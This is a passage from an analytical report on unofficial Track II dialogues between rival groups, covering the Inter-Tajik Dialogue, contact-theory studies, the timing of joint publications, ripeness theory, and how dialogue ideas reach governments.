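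The time between meetings helps build trust. When participants meet again, each side can explain what has happened since and hear how the other understood the same events. They can also compare what people said last time with what they have done since. This gives them some evidence of whether the others are discreet and predictable, which a single meeting can't provide.

### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue

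Tajikistan became independent in September 1991 and soon fell into civil war. A pro-Communist governing coalition fought a loose opposition of Islamists, democrats and nationalists. Estimates of the dead ranged from 25,000 to 200,000, and about one person in seven fled their home.

Three Americans, including Saunders, and three Russians set out to see whether Tajikistanis involved in the war could design a peace process for their own country. The six had worked together since 1981 in a Dartmouth Conference task force on regional conflicts. According to a 2001 account published by the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, the six contacted more than a hundred Tajikistanis to find out who would talk to the other side and who could listen. They looked for people at the second or third level of authority. The core group had ten to fifteen members, and most of the opposition members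 lived in exile in Moscow.

The first meeting took place in Moscow in March 1993. For three meetings the participants mostly vented their feelings about how the war had started and how each side had fought it. Towards the end of the third, in August, someone said that they needed to work on how to start negotiations about conditions for refugees to go home. Most of the others agreed that little else could return to normal until the refugees were home. Conciliation Resources treats this remark as the beginning of stage 3.

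At the fourth meeting, that autumn, pro-government participants asked who would represent the scattered, ideologically divided opposition in negotiations, and how to deal with people responsible for killings. Opposition leaders met in Tehran in December, adopted a common platform and set up a coordinating centre. Two members of the dialogue signed the platform, and at least four joined the centre's steering group.

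Opposition participants brought the platform to the fifth meeting, in January 1994, and the pro-government side questioned them about it for two days. Saunders and colleagues describe the questioning as merciless, which doesn't suggest friendship, but the government's supporters could now compare the answers with a written platform and with what some of the same people had told them in the autumn. They left saying they would report to their government that a basis for negotiation existed. About a month later, the government accepted the United Nations' invitation to talks.

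The group waited until its sixth meeting, in March 1994, to write its first joint text, a memorandum on how the negotiations might work. This moved the group into stage 4. Other dialogues also face the question of when to write a joint text. Official negotiations began in April, and three of the delegates to the first round, one from the government and two from the opposition, were members of the dialogue.

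The peace agreement followed in June 1997. The group kept meeting, and whenever circumstances changed it went back to stage 2 or 3 to decide what to work on. In 2000 its members founded an organisation that ran regional dialogues and helped universities teach conflict resolution. By 2003, ten years after it began, the Inter-Tajik Dialogue had met 35 times.

The dialogue's members claim that they discussed several ideas in the peace agreement before the official negotiators did, and the dates are compatible with this. Their first memorandum proposed four working groups for the negotiations, and the commission that later carried out the agreement had four sub-commissions. They began to discuss a "transitional period" in March 1995, and the 1997 agreement provided for one. Gerd Merrem, a UN envoy who mediated the official talks, wrote that the dialogue had "clearly facilitated compromise at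 the negotiation table". His opinion carries more weight than the organisers' because he was not one of them.

None of this shows how much difference the dialogue made. Diplomats were also pressing the government to negotiate, and the war was becoming more damaging. Negotiators could have thought of four sub-commissions by themselves. Starting in the summer of 1995, the group promoted a consultative forum for the country's regions and political forces more persistently than any other idea. The president and the opposition leader both endorsed it in 1996, but nobody ever set it up.

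The testimony also contains a discrepancy. Conciliation Resources and Slim both quote a senior Tajikistani official as saying that after six meetings of the dialogue, no one could credibly argue that negotiation was impossible. But by their own dates, the government had agreed to negotiate after five meetings. Saunders and colleagues report a similar recollection by the former foreign minister and give the number as five. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on officials' later recollections. There are also few independent accounts. Saunders and Slim helped to run the dialogue, and Mullojanov (2023), who assessed the Tajik peace process for USIP, had been one of its members.

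Saunders considered whether the dialogue had produced the negotiations and wrote, "We cannot make that claim." There is much stronger evidence that the participants learned to work together, because people who spent the summer of 1993 making accusations were drafting a joint text by the following March. But there was no comparison group that did not meet, and Slim accepts as fair the criticism that sustained dialogue works only with the "converted", people who already believe that neither side can solve the problem alone.

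### What studies of contact have found

Social psychologists have gathered much more systematic evidence on whether contact between groups improves their attitudes. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies containing 713 samples. People with more contact tended to have less prejudice. The average correlation was about −0.21, so differences in contact account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Most of the studies were not experiments, so part of the correlation could arise because tolerant people seek more contact, although the experiments showed a stronger effect.

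Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, used stricter criteria, including only studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the results at least a day later. Across the 27 studies that qualified, contact improved attitudes by an average of about 0.39 standard deviations. The effect on racial and ethnic prejudice was considerably weaker, and none of the studies examined that kind of prejudice in adults over 25.

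*Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) is the study closest to a peace dialogue. It followed up young Sri Lankans a year after a four-day workshop for members of the country's different ethnic groups. Participants expressed more empathy for the other group than two comparison groups did, and they gave more money when asked to help its poor children. One comparison group consisted of people whom organisers had nominated but could not include because of budget cuts. This is a good comparison because these people had also seemed suitable for a workshop, but it is weaker than random assignment.

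These numbers do not apply directly to retired generals or AI researchers. The studies mostly measured prejudice, empathy and similar attitudes, which are closest to liking, and not whether people could keep a secret or predict what a rival government would do. Rouhana also notes that many workshop participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they attended, so their attitudes may have less room to improve. A specialist who likes foreign colleagues still has an employer, a security clearance or a reputation to protect. Kaye found that participants could come to value cooperation while still disliking the other side, which suggests that the attitudes these studies measured may not be the ones that matter most.

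The Sri Lankan result is still useful because it suggests that a short meeting can affect people a year later, including what they do with their own money. The same may not hold for someone who must defend an unpopular view in front of powerful colleagues.

### The re-entry problem

The re-entry problem is the difficulty participants have in keeping or defending a changed view when they return from a dialogue to colleagues who weren't there. Those colleagues still interpret events from one side, and may regard sympathy for the adversary as naive or disloyal.

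Participants can privately lose some of the understanding they gained at earlier meetings, which Rouhana calls "unlearning". He saw signs of this in the Israeli–Palestinian groups that he and Kelman convened repeatedly during the 1990s. At each meeting, some participants could not apply what they had previously understood to the latest events, especially when relations outside the group had worsened, and they often had to learn it again. These were influential people who had volunteered for a long process, so the problem is probably no smaller in less committed groups.

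Kelman argues that a new view of the other side as a possible partner forms alongside the old view of it as an enemy, rather than replacing it. A bombing or a change of leadership can bring the old view back in full force. On this account, a participant who returns to the old view after a crisis was not necessarily insincere at the workshop.

A participant who explains the adversary's reasoning in public may be accused of changing sides and may lose the influence that made them worth inviting. Many respond by adding qualifications, but Rouhana points out that an insight loses much of its force by the time someone has made it acceptable at home. This social pressure also helps explain the tension that Kelman and Cohen saw between changing participants and changing policy, since the further people move in private, the harder it is for them to bring colleagues along.

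Some organisers try to prepare participants for the return home. Kaufman's *Toward Innovative Solutions* describes a workshop that ends with a phase on returning to one's own community. Meeting again should help more, because the group can discuss the latest crisis together before participants fall back on their old explanations. What they bring home probably matters as well. An official in Washington may have no patience with an adviser who has grown fond of Chinese colleagues, but may be glad to hear what Beijing is likely to refuse. An accurate prediction is useful even to someone hostile to the other side, so it should survive the return home better than affection does.

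### Comparing stable groups with one-off events

If this account is right, members of a stable group that meets repeatedly will exchange more candid information than participants in a series of one-off events. Candid information here means something the speaker's side has not said in public and that would embarrass the speaker if it got out, such as an admission that an official policy is failing or that a ministry is divided.

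The evidence for the prediction is mixed. Participants in Kelman's single three-day workshop in the early 1980s revealed a good deal. The politicians who went to Des Moines agreed that a bill of rights was desirable, and some took the idea into official talks. Montville attributes this partly to more than ten years of earlier work on Northern Ireland, and several of the politicians already knew each other from previous meetings, so the event was less isolated than it looks. But if a good facilitator can get the same frankness from strangers over a weekend, the expense of bringing a group back for years would need another justification.

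A funder could test whether repeated meetings build trust by paying for two sets of meetings on the same subject in the same year, with the same facilitators and the same total number of days. One set would bring back the same people, and the other would invite new people each time. The organisers would assign participants by lot from a single list of suitable people, to keep the friendliest from being picked for the stable group. Observers bound by the same confidentiality rules would count candid statements without recording who made them. They would also need to check each statement against public sources, because experts sometimes present information their government has already published as if it were confidential.

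Before and after each meeting, participants could forecast specific actions by the other government over the next six months. A short questionnaire could separately measure how much they like each other. The two groups should look much the same at the first meeting. By the third or fourth, the stable group should be making more candid statements per meeting and better forecasts than the other group. If its members have only come to like each other more, the meetings have built friendship but not working trust.

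## When to ask a dialogue for results

If members of a dialogue need three or four meetings before they speak candidly, a group that meets every few months will have little to show for its first year. Funders will have paid for that year, and participants will have had to explain their absences to their employers. Organisers must therefore decide how soon to ask the group for something outsiders can read.

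### Where the pressure comes from

Much of the pressure for results comes from how donors fund dialogues. The practitioners' handbook *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) observes that most organisers start with less money than they would like and go ahead in the hope that success will attract more. They therefore need evidence of success before the first grant runs out, and a published statement is easier to include in a funding application than a change in how participants talk to each other.

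Grants also tend to end before the results arrive. INCORE, a conflict research centre at the University of Ulster, warns that the results of conflict resolution projects can take "years or even generations". Measuring results is also difficult because people want to measure different things, according to *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues*. Some want to know about value for money, and others about the effect on the conflict or whether a facilitator's technique works. A published text is easy for everyone to see, but it is poor evidence on any of these questions.

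Burgess and Burgess report that some funders design the process and look for someone to carry it out, while others leave every decision to the organiser. Burgess and Burgess advise organisers to negotiate when a demand is unrealistic, but accept that the funder usually has the last word. Jones, in Global Brief, thinks a facilitator should refuse money that comes with conditions and tell funders that the process must suit the participants. An established convener with several donors can probably follow this rule more easily than a new one with a single donor.

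Participants want results too, though not always the same ones. Burgess and Burgess report that Palestinians have often joined unofficial meetings to change Israeli political views, while Israelis have cared more about opening lines of communication and making social connections. The Israelis could therefore be satisfied with a friendly meeting that the Palestinians considered a failure. People who attend many dialogues also grow tired of repeating themselves while nothing changes. Interpeace's *Evaluating Dialogues with Peacebuilding Intent* (2006) describes "dialogue fatigue" in Israel, Central America and Peru, and attributes it to poor management and a perception that the talks led only to more talk.

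Officials want something they can use. When negotiations stall on a difficult point, negotiators can refer it to an unofficial group, but they need the answer while they are still negotiating. Even officials who have asked for nothing may judge a dialogue by whether it offers a workable proposal. In the University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy*, Jones says dialogues need clear routes for their ideas if they are to be more than "talking shops".

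Press attention adds to the pressure for results, because a journalist who learns of a meeting will ask what it achieved. Burgess and Burgess advise organisers to keep the media out of confidential dialogues. They also describe projects that work in private, seek publicity for a time and then return to private discussion. An organiser can therefore answer journalists' questions later, without planning the first meeting around them.

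### Studies and experience

The advice to be patient comes mainly from experience. Burgess and Burgess draw on cases and practitioners' accounts, and do not compare dialogues that published early with those that waited. Jones's book, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, calls evaluation a "particularly difficult area" and concludes that the field is more about practice than building theory. Practitioners may well be right about timing, but they have an interest in being left alone to work slowly.

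Research on contact between groups, including a follow-up of young Sri Lankans a year after a workshop, suggests that meetings can change attitudes. This partly contradicts Burgess and Burgess, who say that such changes tend to disappear quickly once people go home. Both the research and their claim support the handbook's advice to measure attitudes again months or years later, since a questionnaire on the last afternoon cannot show which changes will last.

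A USIP review reports a survey of more than 100 dialogue projects that the institute had funded. Over 30 per cent aimed mainly to produce proposals for official use, and more than half aimed mainly to build relationships. It would make little sense to ask both kinds for a policy document after six months. But the survey does not show when the first kind should deliver its proposals, and the review warns that some of the evidence on dialogue is "dubious".

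Guidance for evaluators already allows for slow results. *The Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Interventions* (2022) tells evaluators to consider both immediate results and longer-term, broader effects on society. Yet USIP's *Improving Peace Building Evaluation*, which describes a project that brought funders and practitioners together, reports that better guidelines had not led to much better evaluation, because of problems in how the field is organised. Burgess and Burgess warn that an evaluation whose goals differ from the dialogue's can distract participants. If a funder counts publications, for example, participants who were supposed to be learning how the other side thinks may work on publications instead.

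### How a public text changes a meeting

Suppose eight people from two rival countries are halfway through their first meeting when the organiser announces that the group will publish a joint statement. We can infer the likely effects from what practitioners report about confidential talks, but nobody has measured them in a controlled comparison.

When participants are asked for results, they first become more careful. They had been speaking to the seven other people in the room, but employers and ministers may soon read their words with their names attached. Someone who was about to admit that an official policy is failing now has a good reason to defend it. Burgess and Burgess note that many people arrive expecting a court case or hard bargaining, and that persuading them to behave differently takes time. Arguing over a text is hard bargaining, so it confirms what they expected.

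When a dialogue has to publish quickly, drafting takes time away from analysis. The practitioner Jay Rothman divides his workshops into four phases, in which the two sides vent their antagonism, recognise each other's needs, invent possible solutions and plan action. According to Burgess and Burgess, the process can take months or years. A group that has to publish after two and a half days must start the last phase before it has finished the first. It will spend the final afternoon discussing whether a risk is "serious" or "significant" instead of asking why one side fears the risk more than the other does.

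The wording also becomes weaker, because everyone has a veto. If each participant has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given sentence, and they decide independently, all eight will accept it 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), and a group of twenty only 12 per cent of the time. The actual loss should be smaller, because members of one delegation tend to object to the same things. The sentences lost will mostly be the specific ones, since a sentence that names a government and asks it to do something by a certain date gives people far more to object to than one that calls for further cooperation.

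Finally, some participants withdraw. A serving official may be unable to sign anything, and an adviser may lose access to a minister by signing the wrong thing. They can stay without signing, but readers will notice that their names are missing. If they leave, the group loses some of its best-connected members, and their replacements will have missed the earlier discussions. A failed joint effort can also make relations worse. Burgess and Burgess warn that opposing groups tend to blame each other when a shared project fails.

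The two generals' objection to a joint campaign against torture in Rome fits this account, as does ASEAN-ISIS's failure to issue its statement on Hun Sen's coup. Some foreign ministers still saw the draft statement privately, but they would have seen nothing if the only demand had been for a public text.

But writing can also improve a discussion. In Kelman's workshop of the early 1980s, a revealing exchange began when the Palestinians objected to a written summary. Because nobody planned to publish the summary, the participants could argue about what it left out without agreeing on a public version. This suggests that publication does more harm than writing does.

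### The case for publishing early

A public text can create common knowledge, which a private conversation cannot. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when each side would cooperate only if it expected the other to do the same.

Two governments can both prefer joint restraint on a dangerous project and still carry on, because each doubts that the other will hold back. Suppose each government gains 3 if both hold back, 2 if it carries on whatever the other does, and nothing if it holds back alone. Its expected gain from holding back is 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other holds back, so holding back is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. If each thinks the other is only half likely to hold back, both will carry on.

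If an expert privately tells a counterpart from another country that she is worried, their governments may not learn of it. Even if both governments hear about it, neither may know that the other has heard. A public statement signed by people from both countries removes this doubt. The same reasoning applies within a country. Burgess and Burgess suggest asking whether concerned leaders know that others share their views, because people who think they are alone are less likely to speak up.

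This is probably the best reason to publish, but the signatories are not governments. Publishing makes it common knowledge that the signatories are worried, and it raises *p* only as far as each government thinks they reflect official opinion on the other side. A statement by well-connected advisers should therefore have more effect than one by independent scholars, though the advisers will find it harder to sign.

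An early text can also keep a dialogue going. When a project runs out of money before it finishes, the disappointed participants may conclude that the other side can't be trusted or that dialogue doesn't work, and may be harder to recruit next time. Burgess and Burgess recommend designing a process that will be of some use even if it ends early. A modest text after the first or second meeting meets that goal, and may persuade the sponsor to pay for a third.

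A deadline for a written text also makes people clarify what they mean. A group can discuss "stability" for two years without noticing that one side means an equal balance of forces and the other means no sudden changes. Drafting a sentence about stability will probably reveal the disagreement quickly. Members can also return to the text after a crisis, which is useful because Rouhana found that participants tended to unlearn what they had understood when a crisis occurred.

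A joint text can also be specific, even on one of the world's hardest disputes. The Geneva Accord of 2003, a detailed plan for a final two-state settlement, came out of a dialogue between high-level but unofficial Israelis and Palestinians who had no power to commit their governments. No Israeli government has adopted it, however, so being specific was not enough to get it adopted.

The last argument is that political openings can be short, so a group that waits until it is completely ready may miss one. Organisers who think a technology is advancing quickly have a further reason to hurry. How much weight the argument deserves depends on whether anyone can recognise an opening in advance.

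### Ripeness

The best-known theory of such openings comes from the political scientist I. William Zartman. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) defines a conflict as ripe for negotiation when the parties hold two beliefs. The first is that they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful to both. The second is that there is a way out, meaning that a negotiated solution is possible and the other side is willing to look for one. He considers ripeness necessary but not sufficient for serious negotiations to begin.

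El Salvador's civil war illustrates the theory. In November 1989 the rebels of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front launched their largest offensive, which reached the capital but did not bring down the government or set off a popular uprising. The offensive showed the rebels that they could not win and the country's elites that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought this was when negotiation became a serious possibility.

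Zartman's most useful observation for a dialogue is that when the moment comes, the parties take up proposals that "usually have been in the air for a long time". A good idea may therefore be ignored for years and then suddenly taken up. USIP's *Timing Mediation Initiatives* tells mediators to check whether a conflict is ripe before they begin, but an unofficial group can finish its proposal early and keep it until officials want it.

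Critics doubt that anyone can identify a ripe moment before the negotiations have succeeded. Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, questioned whether the idea was useful at all, and Zartman counts her among several scholars who called it circular. He replies that researchers can look for the two beliefs separately from the outcome, in what leaders say about their losses and about the other side. This answers the charge in principle, but much of his evidence comes from the memoirs and recollections of diplomats who already knew how the negotiations had ended.

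Judgements of ripeness made at the time are less reassuring, because experienced diplomats can disagree about them even afterwards. In June 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Yugoslavia and reported that its leaders did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated for the United States in Bosnia, called this "a crucial misreading". O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, used the Northern Ireland peace process to argue that both ripeness theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective to support predictions. Zartman accepts that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will appear, and claims only that it identifies what must be present.

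He also admits that pain can make people more stubborn. When Iran held American hostages in 1979–81, American pressure seemed to strengthen the Iranians' belief that they were right to resist. Other writers have worried that governments will use "the time is not ripe" as an excuse to do nothing.

*Whither Ripeness Theory?*, by the psychologist Dean Pruitt, offers a version that suits unofficial dialogue better. It replaces two conditions that are either present or absent with variables that can rise and fall, and looks at each actor separately. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, an actor's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will succeed. Ripeness then depends on how broad a coalition of ready people exists across both sides. A dialogue can do little about how much a conflict hurts each side,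 but it can give people a reason for optimism and add a few influential members to that coalition. Jones similarly argues, in reply to those who say unofficial talks should wait, that people who have come to believe in new approaches are part of what makes a moment ripe.

The stalemate in Zartman's theory does not have to involve casualties. He describes the talks that ended apartheid as a response to an impending catastrophe that both sides could see. This makes the idea relevant to dangerous technologies, where most of the harm is still in the future, but also makes ripeness harder to recognise.

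### What to ask for, and when

A dialogue can produce outputs other than a published statement. The outputs below are ordered roughly by how much they cost and how hard they are to take back. The suggested timings are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Output | What it involves | Main cost | Can the group take it back? | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private memo | A participant or the organiser briefs an official in confidence | A leak could embarrass the others | Yes, a second memo can correct the first | After the first meeting, if everyone has agreed to such briefings |
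| Shared glossary | The group writes down what each side means by its main terms | Arguments over politically loaded words | Mostly, in a new edition | Once confusion over words has held up the discussion, perhaps at the second or third meeting |
| Neutral summary | The organiser describes the discussion without naming speakers | Readers may guess who said what | Partly, since nobody has signed it | After any meeting, if participants can check it first |
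| Joint paper | Members write an analysis or a set of proposals together | Weeks of work, and disagreements that may become public | With difficulty | After the group has analysed the problem and has something new to propose |
| Signed statement | Members put their names to a short public text | Reputations at home, and members who cannot sign | Hardly, since withdrawing a signature attracts attention | When the request is specific, the signatories can defend it at home and somebody may act on it |

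The order can change with the subject. A glossary would be a poor first project for a group that had to define the status of Taiwan. A neutral summary can be riskier than a joint paper if it includes a remark that only one participant could have made. If only one delegation sends its government a private memo, the other may feel that it has supplied intelligence and received nothing, so both should agree beforehand on what they may report.

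Groups can start with an even smaller task. Burgess and Burgess recommend that participants help set their own ground rules, because this is usually uncontroversial and shows them that they can agree on something. Writing the rules also gives them practice in drafting before their reputations depend on the result.

A joint paper needs more preparation. The Inter-Tajik Dialogue waited until its sixth meeting to write one. The Ottawa Dialogue, a set of unofficial projects on South Asia that Jones directs, tries to pass its ideas to governments quietly, according to the University of Ottawa's *Dialogue Amidst Conflict*. Participants in one of its projects nevertheless agreed on a set of "Elements of Strategic Stability in South Asia". Quiet work can end in a joint text, and confidentiality gives members time to test their ideas before settling on the wording.

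Signed statements, such as those from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, make sense earlier if they are meant only to show that people on both sides share a concern. A short, general text is enough for that, and the organiser should not present it as a policy proposal. If the group wants to change what a government does, it should usually wait. Meanwhile, it can keep a private draft up to date to publish or hand over if an opportunity arises. Burgess and Burgess think such drafts work best when official negotiators have agreed in advance to consider them, although an independent draft can help if the official talks collapse.

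### Early texts and vague texts

If drafting in public has the effects described above, dialogues that publish from their first meeting will produce vaguer texts than dialogues that wait. Researchers could test this by collecting texts from both kinds of dialogue on similar subjects, removing names and dates that identify the source, and asking readers to score each recommendation without knowing which kind produced it. A recommendation would get one point each for naming who should act, specifying what they should do, giving a deadline or measurable limit, and going beyond what the governments concerned had already said.

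A group that waits until its fifth meeting to publish has had more time to think, so researchers should compare its first publication with what the early publishers produced at their fifth meeting. They would also have to count the groups that waited and never published. Otherwise, the groups that waited would look better because their failures left no text to score. The fairest test would be for a funder to choose at random which of its new dialogues must publish after the first meeting, since groups that volunteer to publish early may have easier subjects or more agreeable members.

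The prediction would be wrong if early publishers scored at least as well as the others at the same stage. If their first texts were vague but their later ones were as specific as the others', publishing early would have done little harm, and the common knowledge it created might well have outweighed that harm. The case for waiting would be strongest if the early publishers' texts stayed vague from one meeting to the next and their best-connected members stopped coming.

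## How ideas pass from a dialogue to a government

Even a text as specific as the Geneva Accord has no effect on policy until somebody in government uses it. When Burton ran his first workshops in the 1960s, he saw no need to plan for this step, known as transfer. *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (Carson, 2012) explains that he expected ideas to move into negotiations by themselves, because his participants were close to decision-makers and the solutions would be obvious. Practitioners took about a decade to recognise that transfer was difficult.

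### Kelman's and Fisher's models

Kelman divided transfer into two parts. A workshop changes how participants see the conflict, and those changes then affect how their governments make policy. Suppose an adviser arrives believing that the other side will never accept inspections, and learns that it might accept them on certain conditions. At home she faces the re-entry problem of holding on to her new view when her colleagues argue against it. If she still holds it, she can put it in a briefing, an article or a speech, or raise it privately with a minister. Policy changes only if the minister finds the advice useful and is in a position to act on it.

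Ronald Fisher, another scholar of these workshops, was more interested in where the results go. His definition of transfer, which Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, quote, covers both "effects", such as a changed attitude, and "outcomes", such as a framework for negotiations. His model, published in 2005, places the workshop between two societies, each with its own leaders, government officials and politically active public. It works roughly as follows:

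1. The workshop produces effects, outcomes or both.
2. Participants take them to leaders and negotiators, to officials in government departments, or to political groups and the public.
3. Officials and public groups use them when they try to influence their leaders.
4. The leaders of the two sides deal with each other, perhaps with new aims or proposals.

A former minister can usually start with the leaders, while a teacher or an activist is more likely to start with the public. An idea can also take several of these paths at once.

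In *Transfer 2.0*, Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020) call the movement of ideas towards official negotiators "upward" transfer and movement towards public opinion "downward" transfer. Ideas that pass from one unofficial dialogue to another move "laterally". The paper also applies the concept of transfer beyond workshops, for example to national dialogue conferences and peace commissions.

Both models help an organiser think about whom to approach, but they do not predict how often an idea will reach a government or what the government will do with it.

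### Five routes

The most direct route is for a participant to brief an official, who need not belong to either side. An Israeli non-governmental organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem passed information and ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. Çuhadar and Dayton report that the mediators tried out some of the ideas in the negotiations. The summit still ended without an agreement.

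Participants can also take office or join a negotiating team, where they can use what they learned without first having to persuade a sceptical official. Three members of the Inter-Tajik Dialogue became delegates to the first round of official talks. Organisers can't rely on this route because they don't know who will be elected or promoted. Researchers also find it hard to trace, since officials are unlikely to say publicly that an idea came from a seminar they attended years earlier.

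Officials who sit in on the dialogue can hear the ideas directly and see how the other side reacts, including hesitations that a written summary would leave out. The drawback is that their presence can make the dialogue less independent of government, a problem known as the autonomy dilemma.

Governments sometimes borrow wording from a dialogue, as the ASEAN Regional Forum did when it adopted a definition of preventive diplomacy that a CSCAP group had developed. This route is the easiest to trace because researchers can compare the two documents, so it may seem more common than it is. Shared wording may also come from an older document.

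Finally, ideas can reach the public, who then put political pressure on the government. Ami Ayalon, an Israeli, and Sari Nusseibeh, a Palestinian, founded the People's Voice initiative to win broad support for a two-state solution. Organisers may turn to the public when officials stop listening. The organisation behind the Geneva Accord worked mainly through insiders while official talks continued, then focused on building public support after the talks collapsed.

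### Water and Jerusalem

*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) offers the most useful comparison of what transfers and what does not. It follows four unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, some about water and others about Jerusalem, to see what reached the official negotiations. Engineers can measure water and work out ways to share it, but Jerusalem's religious and national importance can't be divided that way. A pattern that appears in both is therefore less likely to result from the subject alone.

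One water project was a workshop that the Israel Palestine Center for Research and Information organised in the early 1990s. Carson, citing Çuhadar's article, says it brought Israeli and Palestinian water experts together to look for options that would serve both sides' interests.

Çuhadar found much the same pattern for water and Jerusalem. Organisers relied mainly on recruiting influential people. The initiatives had more effect on the process of negotiation, including what negotiators learned about the problem and each other, than on the substance of what they decided. For example, a negotiator who has learned why the other side fears a water shortage may ask better questions, but the two governments may still not agree on how much water each should get.

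Çuhadar found only one case in which an unofficial initiative influenced the outcome. In that case, the organisers had carried out their transfer strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. But one case cannot show whether all three conditions were necessary or which mattered most.

She also found that transfer suffered when people and ideas moved unevenly into the official talks. If an Israeli participant joins his country's delegation but his Palestinian counterpart does not join hers, only the Israeli delegation will have someone who remembers how the group reached its proposal. The Palestinian delegation may mistake a jointly developed idea for an Israeli demand.

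In their later article, Çuhadar and Dayton conclude from these cases that recruiting influential people was not enough. Someone also had to visit the official mediators, work closely with particular negotiators or get people from the dialogue into the official talks, often as advisers.

A more recent water project had official interest from the start. The Palestinian Water Authority and the Israeli body that administers civilian affairs in the West Bank had disagreed for years about the route of a pipeline. An unofficial environmental forum offered to help and, after four years, mediated an agreement. In July 2022 the Israeli body issued a permit for the 30-kilometre pipeline. This account comes from the Arava Institute, which has an interest in the forum's success. The institute was still appealing for help to get the pipeline built, but a permit is a more definite result than most dialogues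 produce. The forum was working on a narrow problem that both bodies already wanted to solve.

### What organisers planned

Çuhadar and Dayton studied how organisers had tried to make transfer happen. They listed the 79 projects and gathered the views of 39 practitioners, 19 in interviews and 20 in two workshops. Of the 51 projects for elites or professionals, 38 aimed at a political or practical outcome, compared with only one of the 28 grassroots projects.

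The practitioners had five main ways to reach officials through insiders. They sent recommendations to decision-makers, chose participants carefully, involved foreigners who might have leverage, gave the group a continuing role such as policy adviser, or lobbied. Choosing participants carefully was the most popular, yet most practitioners had only vague ideas about how those participants would bring about change and showed little interest in how governments made decisions. For example, an organiser might recruit a minister's former adviser without finding out who now writes the minister's briefing papers.

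Practitioners also disagreed about which participants to choose. One favoured an all-elite group, another wanted technical experts with political connections, and another thought journalists were the most important. Nobody had tested these theories. Only a handful of practitioners had tried to pass their results to other unofficial projects, and some said that competition for donors discouraged cooperation. Officials could therefore receive several proposals on the same subject from groups that had never compared them.

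Because the study relied on organisers' accounts of their own work, it is better evidence about their plans than about their influence. It does not provide a success rate, so it cannot show how much difference better planning would have made. But it suggests that many dialogues failed to influence governments partly because nobody had worked out how they would do so.

### South Africa before the official talks

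In South Africa, ideas from unofficial talks seem to have reached the government through officials and the public at the same time. *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa* (Lieberfeld, 2002) examines three unofficial initiatives from 1984–90 that brought white South Africans together with members of the then-banned African National Congress. Lieberfeld looked for direct effects on official decisions about negotiating and indirect effects through public opinion and party politics.

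Lieberfeld found that the meetings between white South Africans and ANC members helped each side clarify its goals, explore common ground and communicate its conditions for official talks. They also gave a group of officials experience of dialogue, and some of these officials developed a professional interest in official negotiations taking place. Some white participants began to feel that they shared a South African identity with the ANC members, which made the ANC seem less threatening. These participants were in touch with senior decision-makers. Lieberfeld argues that the decision-makers already thought negotiation was necessary, and that the meetings helped make it seem possible.

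Outside government, the meetings made talking to the enemy less shocking. They also sharpened political divisions over whether to negotiate, and encouraged the formation of liberal parties and organisations that supported negotiation. As a result, politicians who favoured official talks ran less risk and had more to gain.

Lieberfeld found that the government and the ANC each used the talks partly to try to divide and weaken its opponent. This doesn't seem to have stopped ideas from reaching the two leaderships, and it may even have helped, because it gave both a reason to pay attention. In *Facilitation and Mediation in South Africa*, a mediator recalls that the ANC, then in exile, also sought contact, asking him in 1984 to help it meet the government unofficially.

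Lieberfeld gives stronger evidence for how unofficial talks can help than for how much they helped. All three initiatives took place in a country that reached a settlement, when rising violence gave both sides other reasons to negotiate. Similar meetings in a country whose leaders saw no need for a settlement might have produced the same conversations without leading to official talks.

### Why Oslo is a poor average

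The Oslo process is the best-known example of an unofficial channel that became official. In early 1992, Ahmed Qurei (also known as Abu Ala), a senior PLO official, and Faisal Husseini, a Palestinian delegate to the official talks in Washington, asked Norway to host informal talks. These had begun by December, while the Washington talks were deadlocked. Carson describes a group of three Palestinians and four Israelis, all with close links to their leaders.

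Israel and the PLO signed an agreement in 1993. Israel recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people and agreed to transfer some territory to Palestinian control. The Palestinians accepted that decisions about Jerusalem and Israeli settlements would come later.

Most dialogues have to pass ideas from one group of people to another. At Oslo, this was largely unnecessary because the unofficial channel became the negotiation. Its participants had unusually direct access to their leaders, and a government hosted the talks. Both sides also had strong reasons to try something new. The PLO had lost support in the Arab world by backing Iraq in the Gulf War, and the first Palestinian uprising had brought the conflict back to international attention.

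Oslo is a poor basis for estimating the chances of transfer because it was a rare success under very favourable conditions. The 79 projects that Çuhadar and Dayton listed give a better picture of what organisers usually do, although nobody has measured how many of them influenced policy.

Oslo also shows that getting ideas into an agreement does not guarantee peace. The two sides never fully carried out the accords, and a second uprising began in 2000. Çuhadar and Dayton cite some critics who argue that the process depended too much on secret talks between elites and did too little to win public support. Çuhadar and Dayton think this needs more research, since grassroots projects were also common after 1993. Even so, a proposal may need to reach the public as well as the negotiators.

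### When the government starts the conversation

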